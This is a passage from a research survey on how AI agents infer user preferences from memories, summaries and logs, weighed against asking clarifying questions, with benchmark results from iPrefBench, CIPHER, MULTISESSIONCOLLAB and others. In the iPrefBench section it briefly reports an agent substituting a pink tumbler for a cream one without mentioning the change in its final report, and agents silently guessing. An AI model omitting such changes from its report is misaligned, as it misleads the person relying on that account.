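One experiment tested ranking candidate goals separately from proposing them, using 30 multiple-choice questions in which the right answer stood in for the person's goal. When the candidates included rewordings of the right answer, pairwise comparison found it every time, while asking GPT-5.4-mini for the most likely candidate worked 59% of the time. When the model had to propose its own candidates, which could leave out the right answer, pairwise comparison was right only a third of the time, no better than the simpler methods.

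In simulated shopping, household and coding tasks, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat agents that read the whole conversation or a plain summary of it, according to language-model judges. This is weak evidence, because choosing the best of several versions after seeing the scores favours GOOD. In Ghose and colleagues' kitchen, although GOOD could use only the person's words and not their actions, it put the right dish first 56.7% of the time, the same as a language model alone.

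### Rewriting the conversation as one request

A summary can also be a new instruction. Liu and colleagues tested this as a remedy when instructions are split over several messages, using a model they call a "mediator" to rewrite the conversation.

The mediator's rules came from five tasks of each kind on which an agent had failed in conversation but succeeded with the complete instruction. A model compared each failed conversation with the complete instruction and wrote a few general rules. One rule is that a user who has not explicitly approved a solution is not satisfied with it. Another is to collect all the numbers from the user's messages and ignore the assistant's guesses.

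GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, scored 86.9% on average when it received the whole instruction at once and 53.6% when it received the instruction in pieces. A plain summary of the conversation raised the 53.6% only to 54.7%, and Mem0, which stores facts and retrieves them, raised it to 56.5%. The mediator raised it to 73.9%, and also raised the score of DeepSeek V3.2 in its reasoning mode from 60.8% to 81.9%. Working out what the agent should now do is evidently more useful than restating what the person said.

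The researchers present the rules as a profile of how a particular user expresses things. But their simulated users all behaved in much the same way, and the published rules are mostly advice on writing up a task. The results support rewriting in general, but they don't show that the mediator learned anything about an individual.

*KAPA* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also stores lessons about tasks. After each practice dialogue, the system analyses why the agent succeeded or failed and files the lesson under a topic, such as cultural events. Each missing detail in the practice data is labelled as either something the agent can infer, such as a city mentioned earlier, or something it must ask about, such as the dates.

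### From a few examples to a rule

Two early systems learned lasting preferences from things people did anyway. The first was the tidying robot in *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023). A user might specify that yellow shirts and white socks go in the drawer, and dark purple and black shirts in the closet. A version of GPT-3 turned these examples into the rule that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark ones in the closet. The robot then applied the rule to objects it had no example for.

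Wu and colleagues tested the language model on 96 written scenarios with 672 new objects. It chose the right place for 46% of the objects with no information about the person, 79% when it worked directly from the examples, and 91% when it first summarised the examples as a rule. The model had the same examples in the last two cases, so the improvement came from the summary. Rules written by a human raised accuracy to 98%, which suggests that most of the remaining errors came from imperfect summaries.

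An older version of GPT-3 placed only 76% of new objects correctly, compared with 84% of the objects in its examples. Its rules were often just lists of the example objects. The scenarios were also more orderly than most homes, with two examples for each place and placements that followed an underlying rule.

### Learning from corrections

The second system, CIPHER, learns from the changes a person makes to a draft. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, designed it for writing assistants, whose users may want a chatty email to a friend and a formal one to their boss. It stores each inferred preference with a numerical representation of the text that the person was working on. For each new piece of work, the algorithm is:

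1. Convert the new text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. Find the *k* past texts with the most similar vectors, and retrieve the preference stored with each.
3. If *k* is more than one, have a language model merge these preferences into a single description, *f*. At the very start, *f* is empty.
4. Write a draft that follows *f*.
5. Let the person edit the draft, and count the tokens (words or parts of words) that they insert, delete or replace.
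6. If that number is no higher than a chosen tolerance, keep *f* as the preference for this text. Otherwise, have the language model describe the preference that best explains the edits.
7. Store the vector and the preference, and return to step 1 for the next piece of work.

GPT-4 played both the assistant and the person. The simulated person had a different hidden preference for each kind of source, such as bullet points for encyclopedia pages and a question-and-answer format for film reviews. The assistant could see each text but not its source label. The table shows the total number of tokens edited over 200 rounds.

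| Method | Document summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference from the first rounds | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One preference, revised every round | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Similar past edits shown as examples | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER, merging five preferences | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| True preference supplied | 6,573 | 1,851 |

Compared with no learning, CIPHER cut editing by about a third for summaries and two-thirds for emails. Two other methods, which learned a single preference for every kind of document, led to more editing of summaries than no learning did. Their edit distances were 65,218, which varied widely over three runs, and 57,915, which was fairly stable. Gao and colleagues suggest that following the wrong preference takes an assistant further from what the person wants than following none.

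Even so, CIPHER's output needed five times as much editing as that of an assistant given the true preferences. When the task was summarising, the preference it inferred was closer to the correct one than to any of the other four in only 48% of rounds, compared with 20% by chance.

### Notes after every session

In *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB*, Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent that takes notes about a person works better with them over time. They created 100 simulated people, each with a personality and three fixed preferences about how an agent should respond. One person might want bullet points, answers of at most three sentences and no unrequested suggestions. Each person worked through 20 problems from each of five sets, one problem per session, for a total of 10,000 sessions per agent. The sets covered mathematics, logic, general knowledge and medicine.

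Only the simulated person could see the problem. They kept a private draft answer and updated it only when the agent's reply was helpful and followed all three preferences. Otherwise, they told the agent what to change and refused to continue until it complied. Each demand counted as a correction, and a session succeeded if the final draft was right.

After each session, the agent reread the conversation and updated its notes. In its prompt, it was instructed to record what the person had asked it to change and how to satisfy each preference, to keep useful earlier notes, and not to invent anything. In later sessions, the agent's instructions included all its notes, and at every turn a language model picked out those most relevant to the current request.

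| Agent | Success: no notes | With notes | After training | Corrections: no notes | With notes | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 41.8% | 46.4% | – | 2.98 | 1.96 | – |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.4% | 45.5% | – | 3.00 | 2.65 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.0% | 35.5% | 36.8% | 2.63 | 2.11 | 1.85 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 36.2% | 35.2% | 39.6% | 2.67 | 2.62 | 2.01 |

All of these models except gpt-oss-20b date from 2024. For Llama-3.3-70B, the benefit grew fastest over the first five sessions and levelled off during the last ten. A study with 19 people had results in the same direction.

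Qwen-2.5-7B did slightly worse with notes than without them until Mehri and colleagues trained it to write better ones, so a model that takes poor notes may be better off with none. The training used sessions with other simulated people and rewarded notes that covered every correction without adding preferences the person had never expressed. Success was then 4.4 points higher than with the notes the model wrote before training.

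With Mem0, Llama-3.3-70B reached 43.3% success and 2.19 corrections per session. Mem0 therefore reduced corrections about three-quarters as much as the notes did, but raised success only a third as much. Mehri and colleagues found that Mem0 tended to store facts from the agent's own answers, such as a remark about communicating with parents. Their notes instead recorded how to deal with the person, for example that they liked a narrative style and a choice of approaches.

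Complete transcripts helped less than notes. On the medical problems, Llama-3.3-70B succeeded 46% of the time with no memory, 44% with all its earlier conversations and 50% with notes. The full transcripts often led to incoherent replies.

### Knowing a preference and acting on it

Mehri and colleagues also gave the agent the true preferences, in the same words that the simulated person received. They expected this to set an upper limit on what notes could achieve. These are the averages for Llama-3.3-70B over the five sets of problems:

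| Condition | Success | Corrections per session |
|---|---|---|
| Person has no preferences | 62.3% | – |
| Preferences, agent has no memory | 41.8% | 2.98 |
| Preferences, agent keeps notes | 46.4% | 1.96 |
| Agent has the true preferences | 46.3% | 1.61 |

Mehri and colleagues attribute the near tie in success to the detailed notes, which also describe when a preference applies and how to satisfy it. That may be part of the reason, but the evidence is weak. The agent with the true preferences did slightly better on four of the five sets, and the averages match only because the note-taking agent led by two points on the hardest mathematics problems. The agent with the true preferences also needed fewer corrections on all five sets. Some of the gap in corrections is unavoidable, because the note-taking agent starts its first session without any notes.

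The first row matters more. The preferences reduced success by about 20 points, and neither the notes nor the true preferences recovered more than five. Better summaries therefore can't remove most of the loss, which comes from the difficulty of solving a problem while satisfying three demands from a simulated person who ignores any reply that breaks one.

The same strictness makes learning unusually easy, because the simulated people complain clearly every time. Real people often put up with an annoying reply, or fix it themselves without comment. The preferences in this experiment also never changed or varied with the situation.

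### Remembering how a person likes to be dealt with

*Why Bother Me Again?* removes those simplifications. Its simulated people reveal their preferences only through their reactions to what the agent does, and they may want different things at work and in private life. The four people are anonymised versions of characters from two television comedies, and most of their preferences come from the scripts. Each person has preferences on 14 matters in each context, including how much the agent explains, whether it acts without approval and whether it makes contact unprompted.

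Each agent spent 99 sessions with each person, covering four simulated months. In five sessions, an action by the agent had an unwelcome consequence and the person changed one preference. The researchers then tested all 28 settings in short new tasks that each forced the agent to choose a setting explicitly. They also tested the five changing settings just before each change.

The table gives averages for GPT-5.6-Sol, Qwen3.8-27B, HY4-Preview and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The second column covers cases where the person's work and private preferences differ, and the agent has to get both right. The third covers preferences that changed, and the agent has to be right both before and after the change.

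| Memory | Correct setting | Right in both contexts | Right before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Search of stored messages | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 22.2% | 14.2% |
| MemOS, another memory system | 50.0% | 19.9% | 10.8% |
| Notes file that the agent reads in full | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| True setting supplied | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

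Choosing at random would give 45.2% in the first column, so three of the four memory systems added almost nothing. The notes file did help, adding about 20 points for one of the four people but less than five for two others.

The three systems that search their memory rarely found anything useful about the person's preferences. Reviewers checked the information available to the agent before it chose a setting. It included a relevant preference in 7 of 334 cases with the search systems and in 60 of 111 with the notes file. The search systems use the person's latest message as the query, and a request to arrange a meeting resembles earlier meetings much more than it resembles a complaint about too many reminders.

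In both this experiment and Mehri and colleagues', the most successful memory was a text that the agent always read in full. The systems also differed in what they stored, so reading the full text may not be why these memories did best. Still, a person's preferences about how the agent should deal with them apply to almost every request and take up little space, so it makes sense for the agent to always read them and to search only for facts about particular tasks.

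When agents were given the true setting, they nearly always made the correct choice, but they did not always behave accordingly. A language-model judge rated only 60% of the replies that followed a correct choice as satisfactory for the five hardest settings, which included short answers and hidden reasoning, compared with 95% for the other 25 settings. For example, one agent chose to hide its reasoning but then added a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons.

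### How summaries fail

The simplest failure is that the agent sometimes doesn't write down what it needs. Qwen-2.5-7B's improvement after training suggests that its earlier notes had missed corrections or recorded them badly. Liu and colleagues' plain summaries lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on database tasks from 52.5% to 44.9%, perhaps because they left out conditions that sound minor in conversation but are essential in a database query.

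In other cases, the information is in the memory but the agent doesn't see it. One simulated person in *Why Bother Me Again?* had objected to an unprompted reminder that the agent sent at work. All four memory systems stored the objection. With the notes file, GPT-5.6-Sol later chose the low level of unprompted contact that the person wanted. With the three search systems, the agent didn't see the objection and chose a high level.

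A summary can also overgeneralise from one episode. The same person once asked the agent to handle one task at a time in a private matter, and this went into the notes file as a general rule. When the person later corrected the agent on a work matter, the correction went into the file only as an exception for closely related items. In a later work task, the person wanted the agent to organise several topics together, but three of the four models handled them one at a time in every attempt.

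The agent has to guess how far a rule extends, and a few examples usually fit several answers. Refusing to generalise doesn't solve this problem, as the older GPT-3's lists of objects showed.

Reliance on outdated preferences is harder to measure. An agent with the notes file was right both before and after a change only 25% of the time, although the models scored 98% when given the true setting. But an agent that never learned the original preference also fails this test, so the 25% figure doesn't show how often agents relied on outdated information. CIPHER's design is weak here because it adds an entry in every round and never deletes one. If someone stopped wanting bullet points, it would retrieve the old and new preferences together and merge them. Gao and colleagues kept preferences fixed, so their results don't show how much harm this would do.

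Finally, an agent may apply a correct preference in the wrong context. The notes file raised the overall share of correct settings but lowered the share of matters on which the agent was right both at work and in private life from 21.8% to 14.4%. An agent that was right 59% of the time in each context, independently, would get both right about 35% of the time. In 27% of the pairs of work and private settings, the agent applied the setting for one context to the other.

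CIPHER stores a context with every preference, but preferences still seem to have spread from one context to another. The simulated person wanted bullet points only for encyclopedia pages. For abstracts of scientific papers, they wanted the style of a tweet, with emojis. By round 20, CIPHER's description for abstracts included both emojis and bullet points, and the bullet points were still there in round 193. Step 6 of the algorithm may explain why they lasted. When a draft needs little editing, CIPHER stores another copy of the description used to write it, including any part the person merely tolerated.

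## Tests in which the agent has both a history and a person to ask

An agent that can both read a record of someone's past and ask them questions has to decide which source to use for every missing detail. Ning and colleagues built iPrefBench (October 2026) to measure how well agents make that decision.

### Phone tasks with two sources of information

iPrefBench has 130 tasks on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps, all set up for one fictional owner, Jordan Avery. The agent sees the screen, taps and types, and can send Jordan a question at any point. Before each task it reads a log of 3,051 past events, such as a cancelled dinner reservation or a monthly transfer to savings. Its prompt tells it to settle open details from the log where it can, and to ask when a detail matters and the log leaves it in doubt.

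The average task depends on about two inferable details and one ask-only detail, and 76 of the 130 tasks have at least one ask-only detail. Where possible, the designers chose ask-only values that differ from the app's defaults, so an agent that accepts the default usually gets the detail wrong. On an ordinary phone the defaults are often right, so failing to ask would do less harm than in these tests.

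iPrefBench tests how well agents use a history more than how well they summarize one, because the agents work directly from the events and never write a summary.

| Agent | Actions completed | Inferable details right | Ask-only details right | Tasks fully right | Interaction recall | Interaction precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.6% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 47.7% | 44.2% | 65.8% |
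| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 39.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 36.2% | 23.9% | 77.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.8% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 36.2% | 15.9% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 77.6% | 67.8% | 33.2% | 31.5% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.6% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 30.0% | 10.6% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.5% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 26.2% | 21.2% | 70.6% |

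Claude Opus 5 completed 91.6% of the required actions but got only 47.7% of the tasks entirely right. It obtained 44.2% of the details that were available only by asking, more than any other agent, and sent Jordan just 46 messages in 130 tasks. Every agent did worse on these details than on those it could infer.

The agents also got some ask-only details right without asking. Kimi K3 asked for 15.9% of them but scored 39.3%, so a fair number of its guesses must have been right. The difference is only a rough guide, because the first figure is an average over details and the second is an average over tasks.

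A language-model judge rated nearly every message as specific and answerable, so poor wording, the most common fault in LHAW's trials, doesn't explain the low recall here.

The results all depend on one fictional person, Jordan. Claude Sonnet 5 played Jordan and also judged the attempts, but human annotators agreed with its verdict on 97% of the tasks they checked.

### A question phase before acting

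Ning and colleagues then added a separate step before the agent started using the phone. The agent had to go through the request and the log, find the choices that depended on Jordan and couldn't be settled from the log, and ask about each one.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | With question phase | Qwen3.8-27B | With question phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks fully right | 39.2% | 53.8% | 26.2% | 35.4% |
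| Ask-only details right | 41.5% | 82.0% | 29.4% | 65.0% |
| Inferable details right | 74.2% | 73.9% | 62.1% | 66.0% |
| Interaction recall | 25.7% | 85.0% | 21.2% | 69.0% |
| Interaction precision | 60.4% | 42.5% | 70.6% | 60.9% |
| Messages per task | 0.24 | 1.37 | 0.21 | 0.84 |

When Claude Sonnet 5 was told to look for details it could learn only by asking, it could evidently identify most of them. Its low recall without the question phase came largely from starting the task too soon.

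Claude Sonnet 5 needed about eight extra messages for each additional task it got right, and Qwen3.8-27B needed about seven. More than half of Claude Sonnet 5's requests were now for something the log already showed, something irrelevant or something it had asked before. Its score on inferable details hardly changed, so the extra requests didn't help it catch its own misreadings of the log. The experiment can't show whether a real person would find the better results worth the extra messages.

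### How much history helps

The researchers also varied how much of the log the agents could see, using a search program to select the events whose wording was closest to the request. With 50 events selected this way, Qwen3.8-27B got 63% of inferable details right, up from 35% without history. It did no better with the full log, getting 62% right.

Searching by similarity worked better here than in *Why Bother Me Again?*, probably because a restaurant request resembles the earlier bookings that help the agent work out what the user wants.

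More history barely changed the score on ask-only details, and it made Qwen3.8-27B less likely to ask for them. As the model saw more of the log, its recall for these details fell from 33.6% to 21.2%, but its precision rose because it asked fewer needless questions. In its written reasoning, it often considered asking Jordan but then decided to guess, sometimes based on past behaviour. A long log contains a precedent for almost any detail, so if Jordan has often booked a table for two, the agent can easily assume that tonight's booking is also for two.

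### Four kinds of error

Ning and colleagues examined all 175 failed attempts by Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B. Mistakes about what Jordan wanted appeared in 89% of Claude Sonnet 5's failures and 84% of Qwen3.8-27B's. The researchers sorted these mistakes by where the missing detail should have come from and whether the agent noticed it had a choice to make.

| | Agent didn't notice the choice | Agent noticed but chose wrongly |
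|---|---|---|
| Ask-only detail | *Silent default*: it booked a round trip for "a few days coming up" on the dates the app had filled in. | *Silent guess*: it booked a ride "with friends" for a group of up to four, but there were five. |
| Inferable detail | *Missed inference*: it reserved a table at a Japanese pub with no seating preference, although Jordan usually sits at the bar in such places. | *Wrong inference*: it recorded a run as "my usual morning workout", although Jordan had switched to cycling. |

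A better memory can't prevent the errors in the left-hand column, because an agent that doesn't notice a choice won't look it up or ask about it. The agent first has to check the values the app has filled in as well as the empty fields. To avoid a silent guess, it then has to judge whether a past pattern is good enough evidence for this occasion. It should have asked about the size of the group, because a ride with too few seats is useless and a question takes seconds.

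*Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (Li, Yao and Zheng, 2026) tested that judgement separately. Models were given a remembered item and a new situation, and had to choose whether to keep the item as a lasting preference, use it only this once, check an outside source or ask the person. For example, a model should ask when someone says "Make it like last time" and several earlier documents would fit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to ask in 50% to 67% of the 12 cases that called for it, depending on the prompt. With so few cases, these percentages are very imprecise.

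### When past behaviour is a poor guide

In 11 of iPrefBench's tasks, the request contradicts a habit, as when someone who usually takes the cheapest ride asks for a premium one. In 10 others, the habit has recently changed, as with Jordan's morning workout. The agents made more mistakes about Jordan's preferences in both groups than in the benchmark as a whole, but the share of actions they completed did not fall by a similar amount.

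In another 13 tasks, the usual option is unavailable. The agents asked 2.3 times as many questions as usual on these tasks, and every agent was right about more of the details it could learn only by asking. An out-of-stock product interrupts the task, but the agent can't see on the screen that a habit ended last month.

Even then, some agents didn't consult Jordan. One searched ten different ways for an unavailable steak until it ran out of steps. Another ordered an insulated tumbler in pink instead of cream and didn't mention the change in its final report. A third left Jordan's regular orange chicken out of a grocery order without looking for a substitute.

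### When the record shows what to ask

In iPrefBench, each missing detail comes from either the log or Jordan, but a record can also show an agent which question to ask. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who has said they can drink strong coffee in the morning but only weak coffee in the afternoon. They now want a coffee to keep them alert for a meeting on the 26th. The record shows why the time of the meeting matters, but the agent has to ask the person what time it is.

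VitaBench 2.0 has 56 simulated users and 819 tasks involving deliveries, local services and travel. The users' preferences change over time, and about a fifth of their recorded behaviour is irrelevant or misleading, such as an order placed for someone else. Claude models averaged 46.0 out of 100 on tasks where the agent needed only the right preference, but 27.4 on tasks where it also had to find a missing fact. The DeepSeek models scored 44.1 and 27.8. The second kind of task has an extra step, so the lower scores alone don't show that the models had trouble asking questions.

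The benchmark also compares three ways of using the record. The agent reads all of it, a summary of up to 4,096 tokens that the agent rewrites after each batch of new events, or passages that a search program selects. The table shows average success over four attempts at each task.

| Model | Whole record | Summary | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.3% | 45.4% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5 | 44.1% | 42.1% | 41.0% |
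| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.1% | 37.8% | 32.0% |
| o4-mini | 21.0% | 27.0% | 26.1% |

Most models did worse with search than with the whole record, but about half did better with a summary, so the researchers' conclusion that most models do worse with a memory holds only for search. The models that did better with a summary were mostly the weaker ones, while the strongest all did worse. This is probably because weaker models lose track of a long record, while stronger ones can use details that a summary leaves out. Claude Opus 4.6 also became less consistent, succeeding on all four attempts at 33.7% of tasks with the whole record and 25.9% with the summary.

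Most models did better with summaries than with search, and one example shows why. A user who likes durian and orders only from shops rated 4.3 or higher asked for a Cantonese dessert. The summary included the minimum rating, and the agent followed it. The search returned the user's liking for durian but not the minimum rating, so the agent ordered a durian dessert from a shop rated 4.0.

The benchmark can't show whether asking could replace a record of preferences, because its simulated users answer questions about their tastes with replies such as "whatever" or "you decide". Even with a perfect memory, agents would still fail most of the tasks they fail now. When the researchers supplied the correct preferences, Claude models scored 51.2 and DeepSeek models 52.7. Supplying the true preferences in MULTISESSIONCOLLAB also recovered only part of the loss.

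### When the person can answer questions about taste

*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lets agents ask about preferences directly. It includes 86 personalised tasks on a simulated Android phone, with four fictional owners. The agent sees a log of what the owner did, while the simulated user who answers its questions sees a full profile of the owner's habits and tastes.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best. It got 44.2% of these tasks right and asked an average of 0.4 questions per task. The researchers attributed two-thirds of its failures to insufficient clarification and 2% to misidentifying a preference. In one task, the owner wanted to remove "the clothes that I do not like" from a shopping cart. The log didn't contain enough evidence of the owner's taste in clothes, but the agent kept browsing the cart instead of asking.

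Seed 2.0 Pro asked about twice as many questions as Claude Sonnet 4.6 but got only about 30% of the tasks right. The researchers take this as a sign that asking more isn't enough. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show what effect the extra questions had. In iPrefBench, where the same model worked with and without a question phase, the question phase clearly helped.

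KnowU-Bench also compared how three small models did with the full log and with selected entries. When the logs had no irrelevant events, selection helped one model and hurt another. But adding irrelevant events to the full log raised all three models' success by 2.5 to 4.7 points. Irrelevant events shouldn't help, so differences of that size may be due to chance.

### When the person has forgotten

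Sometimes the record contains something that the person no longer remembers. *MemU-Bench* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes 118 phone tasks that depend on such facts. For example, someone wants to "modify the meeting time", and the agent has to work out which meeting they mean. The researchers compared four arrangements, all using Qwen3.5-397B.

| What the agent had | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
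| Neither a history nor a person to ask | 13.6% |
| A simulated user to ask | 39.0% |
| A plain summary of past phone use | 35.6% |
| A memory organised by app | 52.5% |

The simulated user gave only rough clues, as a forgetful person might. Asking the user and using the plain summary worked about equally well, differing by only four tasks. The memory organised by app did better than either. It records whether each activity is finished and joins up activities that the person interrupted to use another app. When a request arrives, the agent decides which apps are likely to be involved and reads only the entries for those apps.

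On the tasks they completed, agents that asked also took a less direct route than agents with a summary, scoring 0.62 compared with 0.82 on a scale where 1 means needing no more steps than a person. These results apply to facts about past events, so they don't show that a memory is better than asking when the agent needs to learn a preference or a new plan.

### When the person has no settled preference

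In iPrefBench, every missing detail has a correct value, and Jordan can state it if the agent asks. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, object that people often don't know what they want. Someone buying hiking boots for the first time can give a size and a budget, but may never have heard of lug depth, which affects what ground the boots suit. They can't say what lug depth they want, and their past purchases can't show it either, because they have never formed a preference.

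Saracay and colleagues borrow three categories of feature from economics. People can state a preference about a *search* feature, such as price, straight away. They need to see examples first if it is an *experience* feature, and they need an explanation if it is a *credence* feature, such as the choice between two unfamiliar fabrics.

In one study, 25 people imagined buying a sweater and answered questions about ten of its features. None of them could state all their preferences without help. They stated a preference 85% of the time after requesting examples and 75% of the time after requesting an explanation. The researchers counted any written answer as a preference, so these rates don't show how firm the preferences were.

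The researchers then built a test with 300 simulated shoppers, based on real records of clothing purchases, film ratings and book ratings. Each shopper has a target item but starts out aware of only a few of their own preferences. The agent has up to five turns to ask questions, show examples and explain features. It then recommends five items, and the shopper chooses one based on the preferences they have become aware of. The result counts as correct if they choose the target.

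Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it had the full list of preferences from the start, but 27.6% when it had to talk to the shopper. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% with shoppers who could answer any question, and 27.7% when some features required examples or explanations. None of the five models tested volunteered explanations of technical features.

The researchers report that giving agents the shopper's history had no significant benefit for the two models they tried, but accuracy fell for both models on all three kinds of product. GPT-4.1-mini's average fell from 36% to 24%. The agents also drew out fewer of the shopper's preferences in conversation, which resembles the fall in Qwen3.8-27B's recall when it saw more of Jordan's log.

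Fuller descriptions of the options did help. When the researchers replaced the agents' descriptions of example items with ones that covered every feature in the catalogue, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy rose from 36% to 46%, and that of gpt-oss-120b from 19% to 30%. Part of this gain comes from the design of the simulation, because a simulated shopper forms a preference as soon as a message presents a feature in the right way, and never forgets or revises it. A real shopper might stop reading a description that covers dozens of features.

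The test also assumes that each shopper has a correct choice from the start: something the real person later bought or rated highly. It therefore measures how well an agent helps people discover preferences that the simulation has already fixed, whereas real preferences may depend on which examples the agent shows.

The objection applies mainly to choices between unfamiliar options. Jordan knows how many friends are sharing the ride, so the agent can find out by asking.

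### Combining the two approaches

These results suggest that an agent with both a history and a person to ask should first list the choices the task involves, including any that an app has already filled in. It should then use the history for lasting habits and facts about the past, and ask the person about whatever is particular to this occasion, such as dates, companions and numbers. If the person doesn't know what they want, the agent should show or explain a few options instead of repeating the question.

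iPrefBench's question phase comes close to the first half of this procedure, and its low precision shows where the procedure still fails. Claude Sonnet 5 found most of the gaps but was poor at leaving out needless questions. It could use the value of information to choose which questions to send. None of these experiments tested that combination.

The agent should also avoid skipping useful questions just because it has a record. It could list the details particular to this occasion before reading the record, so that it doesn't mistake an old booking for tonight's plan. It would then need to read the record before sending its questions, since it may find answers to some of them or, as with the coffee order, reasons to ask new ones. When searching the record is slow, the search-or-ask model supports sending a question early and searching while the person is away, but iPrefBench's agents already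 have the log and would gain little from this.

People also differ in how much they want to be asked. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, a person may prefer that the agent ask nothing and proceed on reasonable assumptions. An agent that followed this preference would score lower on iPrefBench for not asking questions.

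## Measurements of cost: attention, time and computing

Questions, memories and wrong assumptions take up time, attention or computing. Researchers measure this in units such as seconds, numbers of questions, wasted actions and tokens, which are hard to convert into one another.

### The person's time and the agent's wait

*Is That Clear?* (2026) timed people as they checked a language model's responses. Those who had first answered clarifying questions took an average of 55.0 seconds to review a response and 60.4 seconds to evaluate it. Those who had not took 80.7 and 81.0 seconds. The questions therefore saved time overall if answering them took less than about 46 seconds. However, people also spent less time on responses that contained errors, so the saving was not purely a benefit.

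The agent's wait is harder to measure. Simulated users reply at once, and the search-or-ask model assumes a cost for each period of delay.

### A budget for interruptions

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, measure how often an agent interrupts a person. They count a message as an interruption if it asks the person for something optional, such as a clarification, a confirmation or a reaction to a suggestion. Exchanges that the task's rules require, such as checking a customer's identity, don't count. An interruption budget limits the number of optional messages per task. The agent's prompt states the limit, and once the agent reaches it, the system blocks further questions and tells the agent to proceed with what it knows.

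Each question also has a price:

price = 1 + (1 − *r*/20) + (1 − *v*/10)

Here *r* is how easy the question is to read and answer, from 0 to 20, and *v* is how much it was worth asking, from 0 to 10. A language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, assigns both scores without seeing the reply. It should give a high *v* only if the conversation doesn't already contain the answer, the agent can't look it up, the task needs it and the person can supply it. A question with *r* = 16 and *v* = 8 counts as 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 units. Asking a customer to confirm their only order counts for more, because the agent could have looked that up.

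Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on customer service for a shop, an airline and a phone company, and on finding products in an online shop. The simulated users gave details only when asked. The agents scored about 35 out of 100 when they could not ask questions, and 49.4 when there was no limit on optional messages, of which they sent an average of 2.8 per session.

| Budget | Attention cost saved | Points lost | Share of total score kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
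|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 question | 73% | 7.1 | 86% | 49% |
| 2 questions | 52% | 4.0 | 92% | 71% |
| 3 questions | 36% | 2.8 | 94% | 80% |

As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, measuring budgets by their share of the total score makes them look better than they are, because the agents earned most of that score without asking anything. Still, the questions that a budget of three ruled out were less useful than average, adding 1.8 points per unit of attention compared with an average of 3.5 for unlimited asking. Someone who would give up more than about two points to avoid one unit of attention should therefore prefer the budget.

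The savings also depend on whether required exchanges count. The agents had more than three required exchanges per session, and fewer optional ones. If each required exchange also counts as one unit, the saving from a one-question budget falls from 73% to 38%.

Just telling agents to ask sparingly saved 16%. LHAW's description of a busy executive had a much stronger effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the online shop, a budget of three questions raised the attention cost by 10%. Agents there had asked only 1.3 questions without a limit, so the budget apparently encouraged them to ask more.

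A question budget that works well for one model can work badly for another. With unlimited questions, GPT-6-Astra and Grok-4.6 each gained more than seven points per unit of attention, while the other six models gained at most 3.3. For the phone company, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9.

Zhang and colleagues also had the agent check each proposed question against a record of what the person had said earlier in the session, then send, rewrite or drop the question. This reduced the attention cost by another 13% at the same budget and lowered the score by 0.8 points. The check required an average of 1.8 extra model calls, about 15,000 tokens and 8 seconds per session. In the online shop, however, it often blocked useful questions because the agent mistook the options on a product page, such as the available waist sizes,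 for the shopper's preferences.

### What annotators found burdensome

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the price reflects what people find burdensome by giving two professional annotators 120 pairs of transcripts, each pair from the same model working on the same task. The annotators, who did not see the prices, chose which conversation was more tiring overall and which had the more burdensome questions. The table shows how often they picked the conversation with the higher total price, excluding ties.

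| Pairs | More burdensome questions | More tiring overall |
|---|---|---|
| Different numbers of questions | 90.8% | 62.5% |
| Equal numbers of questions | 71.7% | 75.0% |

The 90.8% is weak evidence for the formula, because counting the questions ranks those pairs the same way. Pairs with equal numbers of questions are a better test, but the 71.7% for those pairs partly reflects the instructions, which told annotators to consider how frequent, readable and justified the questions were. The instructions for judging overall tiringness named none of these, so the 75.0% is stronger evidence, although with only 60 pairs its uncertainty range is 65% to 85%.

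Most of the agreement came from *v*, the score for whether a question was worth asking. On its own, *v* matched 73.6% of the judgements of which conversation was more tiring overall. Reading effort alone matched 57.3%, which is not clearly better than chance, but the two conversations in each pair differed little in reading effort.

The annotators read transcripts and were not interrupted themselves, so they could judge whether a question looked tiresome but not how it affected someone's concentration. The formula also ignores timing, so a question counts the same whether it arrives during a meeting or while the person is waiting for it.

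### Work lost to a wrong assumption

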